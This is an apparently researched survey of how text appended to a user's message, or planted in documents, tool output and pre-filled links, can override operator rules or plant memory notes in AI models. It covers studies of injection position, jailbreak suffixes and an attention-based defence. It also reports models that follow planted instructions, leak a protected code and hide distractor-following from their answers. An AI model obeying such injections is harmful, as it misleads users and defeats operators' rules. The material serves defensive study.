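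Additions that look like ordinary requests usually ask the assistant to use a particular format or tone, do an extra task or remember a fact. A request to keep the reply cheerful can lead the assistant to leave out a warning about raw egg. An assistant that agrees to remember a company as a reliable source may favour it in later conversations. A user might want any of these, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which rule it breaks or who gains from it.

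Damianakis and Psounis's classification of prompt injections separates an override, which explicitly cancels or outranks earlier instructions, from a plain command, which has "no emphasis, justification, or disguise". It also includes task extension, where the attacker presents a request as a continuation of the current task. Subtle suffixes are plain commands or task extensions. Other classifications blur the difference. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service assistants, has an "adversarial suffix" category that covers both high-pressure endings and endings that impose constraints, so readers can't tell from that category's score whether a subtle constraint works as well as overt pressure.

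### A format with no room for a disclaimer

Suppose the recipe site's operator requires every reply to include the English words "check every label for allergens". A user asks how long to boil an egg and ends the message with a request about format.

| Request at the end of the message | Can one reply satisfy both the request and the rule? |
|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | Yes, if the sentence includes the warning |
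| Answer in JSON | Yes, if the warning has a field of its own |
| Answer entirely in French | No, unless the operator would accept a translation |
| Answer with a number and nothing else | No |

*SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, applies the same test. A tight word limit doesn't count as a conflict, because it only makes the reply harder to write. An assistant that dropped the warning because the user wanted one sentence would therefore have broken the rule unnecessarily.

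In the last row, only "and nothing else" conflicts with the rule. The assistant should give the number and the warning and leave out everything else, which departs from the user's instruction as little as the rule allows. This will annoy a user who wanted to paste a bare number into a spreadsheet, and explaining the warning would add even more unwanted text.

An assistant with both instructions can notice this conflict only by working out what a bare number leaves unstated. Contradictions in test sets are often easier to spot. *ConInstruct* (2025) pairs a request for exactly three bullet points with a ban on bullet points, so both instructions mention the same thing. The indirect requests in IH-Benchmark are closer to the subtle style, because McCauley and colleagues wrote them so that an ordinary answer would break the rule.

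A detector also needs harmless requests in its training data. In one example from *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026), the system message requires JSON and the user asks for plain prose. The normal examples in that dataset leave the user message empty, so a detector could tell the two groups apart just by checking whether the user wrote anything. It might then flag a harmless request for a one-sentence answer. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses a better mix for this purpose, with instructions that fit the system prompt, instructions that don't, and text with no instructions.

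### Why checks on the result can miss it

A security check can examine what an assistant did instead of what someone asked it to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), which classifies prompt injections by nine properties, describes small additions that can pass this kind of check too. In one example, a user wants a summary of an invoice, and the assistant reads planted instructions to report a total of $50 instead of $500. The assistant still only writes a summary, so a check for forbidden actions finds nothing wrong. In another, the assistant sends a report to the user's supervisor, as asked, and also to an attacker. A check that the supervisor received the report would pass.

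An attack that adds no action and leaves the user's task intact evades both checks. With the planted saucepan recommendation, for example, the user gets the correct boiling time and the assistant calls no tools. In a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same two properties, planted text let the assistant finish summarising a document but led it to store an instruction that affected later conversations.

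Chang and colleagues exclude instructions in the user's own message, so strictly speaking their categories cover only text that arrives through documents, emails and similar sources. The problem is probably worse for a suffix because it is labeled as the user's text, and a system that restricts what text from untrusted sources can do would have no reason to restrict it.

There is some evidence that attackers are seldom subtle. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that 99% of the injections it identified on web pages openly tried to replace the assistant's task, and 43% reinforced the attempt with jailbreak-style language. But the search relied on indicators of injection, so it may have missed subtler attacks, such as a polite request to mention a product. The 99% figure shows that open attacks are common on the web, but it is much weaker evidence that subtle ones are rare.

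### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrates an added task in a small experiment. Howard prepared two PDFs of an Algebra II quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second also contained text that software could extract but a human reader couldn't see.

Some of this text was plainly meant for an AI. It asked the solver to identify its provider and version, requested a cryptographic signature and included an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Another part was simply a sixth problem, to solve

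*t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0.

Howard gave each PDF to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet, without mentioning hidden text. Both assistants solved the visible problems in both PDFs. With the second PDF, both also solved the sixth problem, finding the roots 3 and 8. Neither carried out the signing request, reproduced the phrase from the film or visibly answered the question about its identity.

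Both assistants noticed that the problem was out of place. Claude noted that it was in the file's text layer but not on the printed quiz, and said it had answered the problem to be complete. Codex said it treated embedded notes to an AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem.

Claude probably answered the sixth problem because it resembled the rest of the work. An assistant can evidently reject some planted instructions and still follow a nearby one that expands its task. It is less clear whether Claude made a mistake. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a teacher who had accidentally lost a question in the layout would be grateful for the extra answer. Claude's note also gave the user the chance to delete it. This wasn't an override, because there was no operator rule to break.

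Howard acknowledges that the experiment can't give a failure rate, because it consists of four answer sheets, one for each assistant and version, and that it didn't control how either assistant read the PDF. Howard also notes that the hidden sixth problem, unlike the hidden signing request, was harmless, on topic and not addressed to an AI. Any of these differences could explain why the assistants treated the two items differently.

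The text was in an attached document, which an assistant has some reason to treat as material to work on. If the same equation had come at the end of the user's message, the assistant would have had even less reason to leave it out.

### Endings that ask for nothing

Text that contains no request can still change a model's answer. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested 24 prompt variations on 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, using GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, which are now old models. Adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers. Specifying an output format changed at least 10% of predictions.

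Many of these changes cancelled out:

| Variation, tested on GPT-3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer as a Python list (the baseline) | 78.6% |
| Baseline with a space at the end | 78.4% |
| Baseline with "Thank you" | 78.0% |
| Answer in XML | 74.4% |
| Baseline with a jailbreak that restricts wording | 67.1% |

Adding the space lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a net loss of roughly 20 correct answers, so changes from wrong to right nearly offset changes from right to wrong. Thanking the model also had little effect on accuracy. But in the study's printed example, "Thank you" comes between the instructions and the film review, so it doesn't quite test an addition at the end of a message.

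The jailbreak in the last row is the closest to a subtle suffix. It tells the model to avoid certain words and constructions, and it cut accuracy by 11.5 points on questions that needed no jailbreak. Limits on wording can evidently affect a model's answers as well as its phrasing. Two persona jailbreaks did far more damage, making about 90% of GPT-3.5's replies invalid, mainly because the model refused to answer.

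Leading models have since become less sensitive to stray characters at the edges of a prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added spaces, quotation marks and line breaks to the beginning and end of multiple-choice questions. The most damaging version lowered scores by an average of 0.77 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1.87 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 21.61 for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words lowered the leading models' scores more, by up to 9.32 points for GPT-5 and 6.49 for Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

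These studies measured whether models answered correctly, not whether they obeyed an operator. But they suggest adding a neutral ending of about the same length as a control in suffix tests, because a model that omits "thyme" after a polite request for brevity might have omitted it after any extra sentence. An ending can also have a more systematic effect. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that suffixes carrying features from benign data weakened models' safety behaviour.

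### Attack or ordinary ambiguity

Most people who ask for a bare number just want the number. If their request conflicts with the system prompt, the prompt's writer didn't foresee that case. Calling the request an attack would distract the operator from an easy fix, which is to state in the system prompt that the allergen warning must appear whatever format the user requests.

A user who knows that the system prompt requires a warning can choose a format because it leaves no room for one. The request is worded the same as one from a user who doesn't know the rule, and the warning is missing in both cases. Politeness is not enough to make a request legitimate, because attackers can be polite too.

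You can't tell from the wording alone whether a sentence is text to summarise or a command to follow. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence requesting that the completed report be sent to an address below. That sentence is something to summarise if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

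Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, since an operator can infer almost nothing from one request for a number. If the same user sees the warning, asks for a number, then for one word, then for a table with no space for notes, the operator can reasonably infer that the user is trying to remove the warning. It also helps to know whether the user has a motive, as a reseller who wants to republish the site's answers without warnings would.

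When a third party wrote the addition, concealment is often the best clue. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reported on a court document containing a hidden instruction for any AI model that received it to "aim to ensure remediation". Those words could pass for an ordinary request in a letter to a lawyer, but it is hard to find an innocent reason for hiding text that favours one side from human readers. A Connecticut court sanctioned a self-represented litigant for hiding text meant for AI, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026).

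Hiding an instruction doesn't prove a bad purpose, though. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports about 1,500 injections that tried to manipulate someone's reputation, but also about 4,000 meant to protect data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots. Teachers also hide instructions. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, put one in white text in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, according to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026). It said to include the word "Madagascar", according to The Daily Dot's *Professor Says Hidden Word in Test Caught Students Using AI* (2026).

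Gibson found that 32 of 35 students had pasted the question into a chatbot and handed in the result. The hidden request reached the assistant in the user's own message, so this case is closer to a third-party suffix than Howard's quiz is. The share of students caught, 91%, is not the request's success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other three used a chatbot.

Under the *Publication Ethics* of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), hiding a prompt in a submitted paper is misconduct if it is meant to win a favourable review from an AI, but acceptable if it is meant to detect reviewers who use one. In Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), one author who had hidden a prompt compared it to putting hot sauce in a lunch that a colleague keeps stealing. ICML instead compares a prompt that seeks a favourable review to a bribe, which is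 wrong to offer even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers themselves hid an instruction in each PDF submitted for 2026. It directed AI models to include in their reviews two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. In earlier trials, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. The method exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

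ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which set the rule for authors that year, defines prompt injection as text inserted "with the intention to manipulate LLMs". The organisers' own instruction fits that definition and differs from an author's injection only in the organisers' purpose and authority. Not everyone accepts this distinction. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told colleagues that such traps presume bad faith and damage trust.

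When an addition to a request breaks no rule, the harm it could do is a better guide for the assistant than a guess about why it was added. A false invoice total could cost the user money even if it got there by accident, whereas an extra algebra problem only adds a few lines to read. Intent does matter when a court, a conference or an operator decides whether to punish someone.

If an assistant has signs that the user never saw a request, it can point the request out and ask about it, or at least disclose what it did, as Claude did with the sixth problem. Either response would have ruined Gibson's trap and the conference's, but an assistant that kept quiet for the professor would also have to keep quiet for the litigant.

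## Whether text at the end carries more weight

A user who wants a reply without the word "thyme" can say so before or after asking how long to boil an egg. Under the instruction hierarchy, this choice mostly makes no difference, except that a later instruction can supersede an earlier one of equal rank. It may still affect a language model's reply, because the end of the message is next to the point where the reply begins. When researchers move the same text around, it usually works better at the end, but the advantage tends to be modest, and the kind of message that carries the text seems to matter more.

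### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer uses one token's vector at a time, and only attention brings in information from other tokens. Attention compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights between 0 and 1, and adds up transformed versions of the earlier vectors in proportion to those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, so the same step can bring in information from both the previous word and a heading far above it.

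In these models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The operator's rule about thyme is at the start, so the model processes it without any information about the egg question or the suffix. The suffix can draw on both the rule and the question, as can the template tokens after it, which close the user's message and open the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last template token. The rule, the question and the suffix can therefore affect that first token only by influencing this vector, either directly or through the tokens in between.

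Attention weights depend on content as well as position, so a rule thousands of tokens back can outweigh the sentence just before the reply. But some models have layers that favour nearby text. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of false memories planted through documents, includes models that alternate between local attention, which covers only recent text, and global attention. In a long chat, a local layer at the end of the prompt could draw directly on the suffix but not on the system prompt, though in a short chat both may count as recent. Training may also teach models to favour the end of a message, since the last sentence is often the request that needs an answer.

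### Moving text within a user's message

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of a suffix's position. The researchers gave benchmark questions on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Into each user message they inserted an unrelated task, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, and an instruction meant to spoil the original answer. No reply could satisfy both tasks.

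Across six models, the inserted text cut accuracy by an average of 60.4% at the end of the message, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. The end was the most damaging position except when the inserted text was a puzzle about balancing parentheses, which did slightly more damage in the middle. Text at the start still did about four-fifths as much damage as text at the end, so most of the effect did not depend on position.

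The average combines results from very different models. On the general-knowledge test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99.0% without a distractor and at least 84.9% with any distractor, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.2% to below 1%. Results from a model that fails almost every question wherever the text appears can't show much about the effect of position, so the average may understate that effect on models that resist some attacks and not others. All six models are also well behind current models.

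A wrong answer doesn't always mean the model obeyed the added text. On a test of instruction following, adding coding problems to the prompts cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-Llama-8B from 56.4% to 10.2%, but a judge model classed only 21.0% of its answers as distracted. The model's average output rose from 2,110 tokens to 28,718. Some of the damage probably came from long, muddled reasoning, which is a different failure from leaving out the word "thyme" because a user asked.

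An instruction can override a system prompt without coming at the end. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the user's conflicting instruction always came before the task, yet Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

### Documents and tool output

Agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, also read text that the user didn't write. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted identical instructions at the start, middle or end of the files, web pages and messages that agents read during their work. They counted only runs in which the agent read the planted instructions.

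| Where the added text was | Models | What the figures measure | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages (Zhang and colleagues) | Six reasoning models | Average fall in accuracy | 48.7% | 52.5% | 60.4% |
| Tool output (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Attack success | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Workplace apps (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Attack success | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
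| Files in coding tasks (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Attack success | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Placing the text at the end had its clearest advantage over the start, 11.7 percentage points, on GPT-4o, the oldest model in the agent study. In workplace apps, moving the text from start to end more than doubled its success rate against GPT-5.4, but from a very low base. As the researchers stress, the end worked best in all three settings, but its advantage in coding files was only 0.4 points, which is close to no effect.

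The type of file mattered more than the position within it. GPT-5.4 followed the planted text 2.6 times as often in documentation files as in code or data files. It obeyed an instruction to list every file in the project 86% of the time when the instruction was in a README, the file that introduces a project, and 30% of the time when it was in a data file. A README often contains directions for people working on the code, so an agent has some reason to follow instructions there. Attacks succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the trend was weak and, with only 15 files, could easily be due to chance.

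Guo and colleagues also changed the order in which an agent read its sources. They ran one workplace task with four sources in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the affected source first and 4.9% when it read it last, and the margins of error overlapped. If the most recent text had an advantage over the whole run, the attack should have succeeded most often when the agent read the affected source last.

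*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 long tasks in 28 simulated environments. It also found that planted instructions worked better near the end of a tool's output, but they worked better when the agent met them earlier in the run, too. These findings may both hold because an agent usually takes its next action after reading a tool's output, so the end of an email is close to the next action whether the agent reads that email first or last. Meeting an instruction early may help because it leaves more steps in which to carry it out. However, the read-order experiment, which used a single task, found no clear benefit from coming early.

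### Position or role

In their coding tests, Guo and colleagues also put the planted text at the end of the user's prompt. GPT-5.4 then obeyed it every time for four of the seven harmful aims. When the text was in a file instead, two of those four aims succeeded at most 17% of the time, whatever the file type. An attacker might conclude that the end of a user's message is an exceptionally effective place for planted text.

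The same text was about as effective in a tool's description, where it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on those four aims. Tool descriptions usually come before the user's message, so they don't benefit from being next to the reply. Like a user's prompt, though, they normally tell an agent what to do. A suffix therefore probably gains more from having the user's role than from coming last in the message. The experiment didn't test the same text at the start of the user's prompt, so it can't settle this.

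Position also matters less when an attack hardly works anywhere. Across the three settings, the planted text succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 2.6% on Claude Opus 5, compared with 67.0% in coding tasks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are all for text in the agent's surroundings, so they don't show that the same models would resist a suffix in the user's message. GPT-5.4's results suggest that success rates could differ greatly between the two.

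### Distance from the operator's rule

As a conversation gets longer, the system prompt gets further from the reply, while a suffix stays next to it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) measured the effect of that distance in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. In one test, the system prompt required Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for a reply in French. The model kept to the English rule 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange between a user and the assistant separated the two instructions, and never when eight did.

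When the researchers asked the model specifically to check for a conflict, it detected the request for French with near-perfect accuracy, even in the longer conversations. It was similarly good at recognising that a French reply broke the rule. The model could still find the rule, but distance had weakened the rule's effect on the reply. This gives operators a reason to repeat a rule after the user's text, although doing so makes the prompt longer.

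Such tests change more than distance. For rules such as those about capital letters and word counts, Kariyappa and Suh inserted exchanges from a general chat dataset, in which the assistant's replies presumably didn't follow the rules. By the end of the conversation, the model would have seen several examples of an assistant ignoring the system prompt, and it might have copied them. A fairer test would insert replies that obey the rule. This objection is weaker for the English rule if the inserted replies were in English.

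### Cutting the path from the suffix to the reply

Experiments on position show that a suffix works, but not how it comes to influence the reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied this mechanism in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), focusing on the unreadable, optimised suffixes that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Most of their analysis used Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, with 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests.

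Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time. The suffix stayed in the prompt, but the tokens in that stretch could no longer draw on it directly. The attacks almost always failed when the researchers blocked attention to the template tokens just before the reply, but only occasionally failed when they blocked it to the reply's opening words.

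The suffix might have worked only by making the model begin with a word such as "Sure", after which it would carry on helping. To rule this out, the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still turned more than 60% of successful attacks into failures. The researchers also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attempts at the same requests, and most of those attempts then succeeded. In this model, the effect of an optimised suffix therefore passes largely through a few template tokens that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

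### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each stretch of the prompt contributes at the last template token. Let *a* be the vector that attention adds to that token in one layer, and let *a*<sub>S</sub> be the part of it that comes from a stretch of text *S*. The dominance score of *S* is

*D*(*S*) = (*a*<sub>S</sub> · *a*) / (*a* · *a*).

The dot here is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Suppose a suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest scores 0.25. The suffix's second entry adds nothing to its score because the rest of the prompt cancels it. The scores always add up to 1, but they aren't quite percentages, because text whose contribution points against the total has a negative score.

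The researchers attached several kinds of suffix to the same 30 harmful requests. The readable ones included historical facts, instructions to write in capitals, forceful demands for a greeting and a handwritten jailbreak. The optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, averaged over the upper half of the model's layers. When these suffixes worked, the harmful request contributed very little.

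These endings all came in the same place, so position can't explain the difference. Coming last puts a suffix close to the reply, but a historical fact in the same position doesn't dominate the template tokens. Among 350 optimised suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

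*Hidden in Memory* found a similar pattern for readable instructions at the end of documents. In every model the attack could fool, the planted text received more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The difference was about 60% on Gemma-4-26B and 75% on Qwen-3.6-35B. However, gpt-oss-20b also gave the text a fair amount of attention but never obeyed it in a limited set of tests. A model has to attend to an instruction to refuse it, so high attention alone doesn't indicate obedience. The link between attention and success is also only a correlation, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the outcome by intervening in the model.

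### Turning down the strongest links

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that requires no further training. It finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces each to a tenth of its strength. This doesn't require detecting a suffix or locating where one begins.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in general-knowledge score |
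|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The starting rates match because the researchers built a test set for each model with a similar mix of successful and failed attacks. Scores on a second test, which measured how well the models followed ordinary instructions, fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

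These results do not apply directly to the egg question. The study covered only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and one family of optimised suffixes. The requests were also harmful, so the suffix succeeded by stopping the model from refusing. If a suffix crowded out the egg question as thoroughly as these suffixes crowded out the harmful requests, the user wouldn't get a boiling time.

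Timing may also differ. A model usually shows in its first few words whether it will refuse, so the tokens just before the reply are especially important. However, it can add the word "thyme" in any sentence, and by then it is also drawing on the reply it has written so far. A possible problem for the defence is that the strongest links from a user's text may sometimes belong to a legitimate request, such as one for an answer in French. The small drop on ordinary instructions suggests this is uncommon, but the researchers tested the defence only against optimised suffixes, not plain sentences.

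### How models represent the conflict

A model that follows the user over the system prompt may have missed the conflict between them, or it may have detected the conflict and favoured the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* looked for signs that the model had detected the conflict in the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier predicted from this vector whether the reply would follow the system prompt or the user with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

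A classifier that didn't look inside the model reached 80% using only the type of rule, the style of each message and which side held which rule. The extra 17 points are therefore more informative than the overall accuracy. The best classifiers scored 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, 20 and 16 points above the same kind of baseline. The outcome could thus be read both from models that tended to favour the user and from one that gave weight to the system label.

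On those last two models, a classifier trained at the end of the system message did no better than chance at later points in the prompt. This is to be expected, since the model had not yet processed the user's conflicting instruction at the end of the system message. The classifiers also predict only which instruction the model will follow, so their success doesn't show that Llama represented the operator's rule as having higher rank and then disregarded it.

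The study then tried to change the outcome by adding a vector to Llama's internal activity while the model wrote its reply, a technique called steering. The tests covered four conflicts, such as bulleted versus numbered lists and past versus present tense. The vector was the average of four directions, one from a classifier for each conflict. Steering raised the share of intelligible replies that complied with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Zeng's earlier attempt to steer the same model had failed.

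The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 0.156, so a direction can predict the reply well without having much effect on it. Even the successful vector had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of rules.

Steering also damaged some replies. In one example, the user asked how to save money and wanted the answer in the past tense, while the system prompt required the present tense. At a slightly lower strength than the best setting, the model switched to the future tense and told the user that they would not find any practical ways to save. The automatic check passed this reply because it contained no past tense. At another setting, with a different vector, 98.3% of the outputs were repetitive loops, which is why the main score excludes broken text. The rise to 0.530 shows that internal activity can affect which instruction the model follows, but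 the result comes from one small model and four harmless conflicts.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence, because they write out steps that researchers can compare with the final reply. Kariyappa and Suh used this to divide failures to follow the hierarchy into three stages. If a user's suffix bans "thyme" and the assistant leaves the word out, the failure could have happened in any of these ways:

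| Stage | What the written reasoning contains |
|---|---|
| Identification | No mention of the operator's thyme rule, or a wrong version of it |
| Conflict resolution | Both instructions, but a decision to follow the suffix |
| Realisation | A correct decision to include "thyme", which the reply then doesn't carry out |

The study tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs of conflicting instructions adapted from the IHEval benchmark, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. Of these conflicts, 541 involved rules such as word counts and capital letters, and 1,860 involved safety, including attempts to extract protected text. An evaluator model classified each failure by the first stage that went wrong.

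When the two instructions were close together, Qwen's failures on ordinary rules came mostly from considering both instructions and choosing the wrong one. As the distance grew, its reasoning more often omitted or misstated the operator's rule. Gemma's failures shifted in the same direction, although it failed less often. This suggests that operators of long chats should worry about whether the rule enters the model's reasoning at all, while in short chats with a model like Qwen, the bigger problem is how the model resolves the conflict.

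The safety conflicts had a different pattern. Gemma remained highly compliant at every distance, while Qwen failed more often, mostly at conflict resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures rose modestly with distance and were mainly in realisation. In one such failure, the system prompt contained a secret code that the model was forbidden to reveal, and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In its reasoning, the model correctly noted that the code had to stay out of the reply, but it included the code in the pseudocode. The model failed to apply the operator's rule while converting the text into another form, even though the rule was neither too far away nor outranked.

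A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of how it reached its reply, but Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that it is incomplete. A model can also mention a conflict without resolving it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradictory instructions in 34.3% of its replies, yet the system label had almost no effect on which instruction it followed. Gemma's chat template has no separate system role and puts the operator's text in the user's turn, so the model may have had little basis for distinguishing the operator's instruction from the user's.

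The final answer also doesn't always show what happened in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that in 75% of the cases where the added text distracted DeepSeek-R1, the model followed the text in its reasoning but gave no sign of it in its answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 30%. A language model sorted the cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a user who sees only the answer might not be able to tell that a sentence at the end of the message had changed it.

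## How appended text reaches deployed assistants

A user who wants to drop the thyme rule can simply type the suffix. A stranger who wants an assistant to recommend a saucepan has to get a sentence into somebody else's message. There are four main ways to do this:

| Route | What the user sees | Role the added text gets |
|---|---|---|
| A link that pre-fills a prompt | A button or link, then the prompt in the chat box | User |
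| A copied prompt | The full text, if they read it | User |
| A browser extension | Possibly nothing | User |
| A third-party app | The app's own chat box and the reply | Whichever role the app assigns |

A message's role matters because OpenAI gives any instruction in unquoted plain text the authority of the message that contains it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for systems in which one component accepts another's output without checking it. An assistant inherits trust this way when it treats everything in the user's role as the user's own words.

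### Links that pre-fill a prompt

Most major assistants accept links with a prompt in the address. Clicking one opens the assistant in the user's account with the prompt already in the chat box, and the assistant may run it immediately. Many websites use these links as a convenience, in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

The website's owner writes the whole message. The request for a summary is the benign request, because the user agreed to it by clicking a button that advertised it. Anything the button didn't mention is the suffix. Hovering over the button shows the address, which contains the prompt, but a user has little reason to inspect a long address when the label seems clear. The assistant receives one block of text in the user's role, with nothing to show which part the user agreed to.

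In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of companies that use these links for promotion. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, and food and recipe sites. A typical prompt contained a request to summarize a page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included sales copy for the assistant to store, with a list of product features.

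Every case involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. One of the companies was a security vendor. Another company's prompt promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site.

These prompts are the saucepan suffix in commercial use, and the instruction hierarchy usually gives the assistant no reason to ignore them.

The study counted fifty distinct prompts as attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note. It does report that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The count could also understate how common the practice is, because a button that nobody emailed wouldn't appear in email traffic.

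Microsoft also describes hypothetical scenarios in which a business fails after a manipulated assistant recommends cryptocurrency, and a parent gets biased advice about a children's game. The study documents no actual victims.

### Why the route appeals to promoters

Microsoft traced the prompts to free, purpose-built tools, including ready-made code and website plugins. With these, a company can use the technique without knowing anything about language models. Promoters market the tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of getting a site to appear higher in search results.

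The company can use the same wording for every visitor and place it under every article on a site. If *n* people click a button and a share *q* of their assistants store the note, the company gets *nq* stored notes. For example, 10,000 clicks and a 2% success rate, both invented figures, would produce 200. A promoter can therefore do well with a success rate that would be too low for an attacker targeting one particular person. Failed attempts do the promoter almost no harm, and most users won't complain because they get their summary either way.

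The useful answer also hides the addition. A user who asked for a summary and received a good one has no obvious reason to look back at the prompt, though they have more reason if the assistant mentions in its reply that it has saved a note.

Many assistants now keep a memory across conversations, which may include a user's preferred formats, details of past projects, or standing instructions. A note that a saucepan company is trusted could affect an answer weeks after the click, when the user asks which pan to buy. By then the suffix is no longer in the prompt, and the assistant may treat the note as the user's preference. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the same problem with hidden text on web pages, which an agent can store as fact and rely on in unrelated tasks weeks later.

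Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site with a comment section or forum may trust whatever visitors post there. A company that promotes itself this way could therefore also be helping strangers whose posts it hasn't checked.

### Whether a stored note changes later answers

Microsoft demonstrates the technique with a fictional website, and the assistant's settings afterwards list that site as a trusted source. This shows that the assistant stored the note, but not that the note changed a later recommendation.

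*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested separately whether an assistant stores a user's passing remark and whether the stored remark affects later answers. The user made the remark during a chat about an ordinary task, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. The assistant then wrote notes on the chat and later answered a benchmark question with those notes available. Across five models, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms when the chat included the remark, compared with 0% to 5% when the same chat left it out.

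The effect on later answers was much smaller. The study measured how often an answer left out information that mattered to the user's decision. Compared with the same chat without the remark, this omission rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for Haiku, a borderline result. The other three models rose by 3 or 4 points each, which was not statistically significant. Gemini's omission rate was 27% after the chat without the remark, compared with 16% in the baseline condition, so much of what looked like an effect of the remark came from having had an earlier chat.

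The study tested users' own remarks, so it doesn't show how well promotional notes work. An explicit instruction to favour a company might have a stronger effect than a note about someone's temperament. But anyone measuring memory attacks should use a similar control, comparing later recommendations after a summary that contains the planted instruction with those after the same summary without it. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of reading the company's article for an effect of the instruction.

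Getting an assistant to store a note may not be hard. In *Hidden in Memory*, plain requests planted in documents nearly always got GPT-5.4 to store one, but worked much less often on Claude Haiku 4.5. A pre-filled link puts the request in the user's message, where asking an assistant to remember something is normal.

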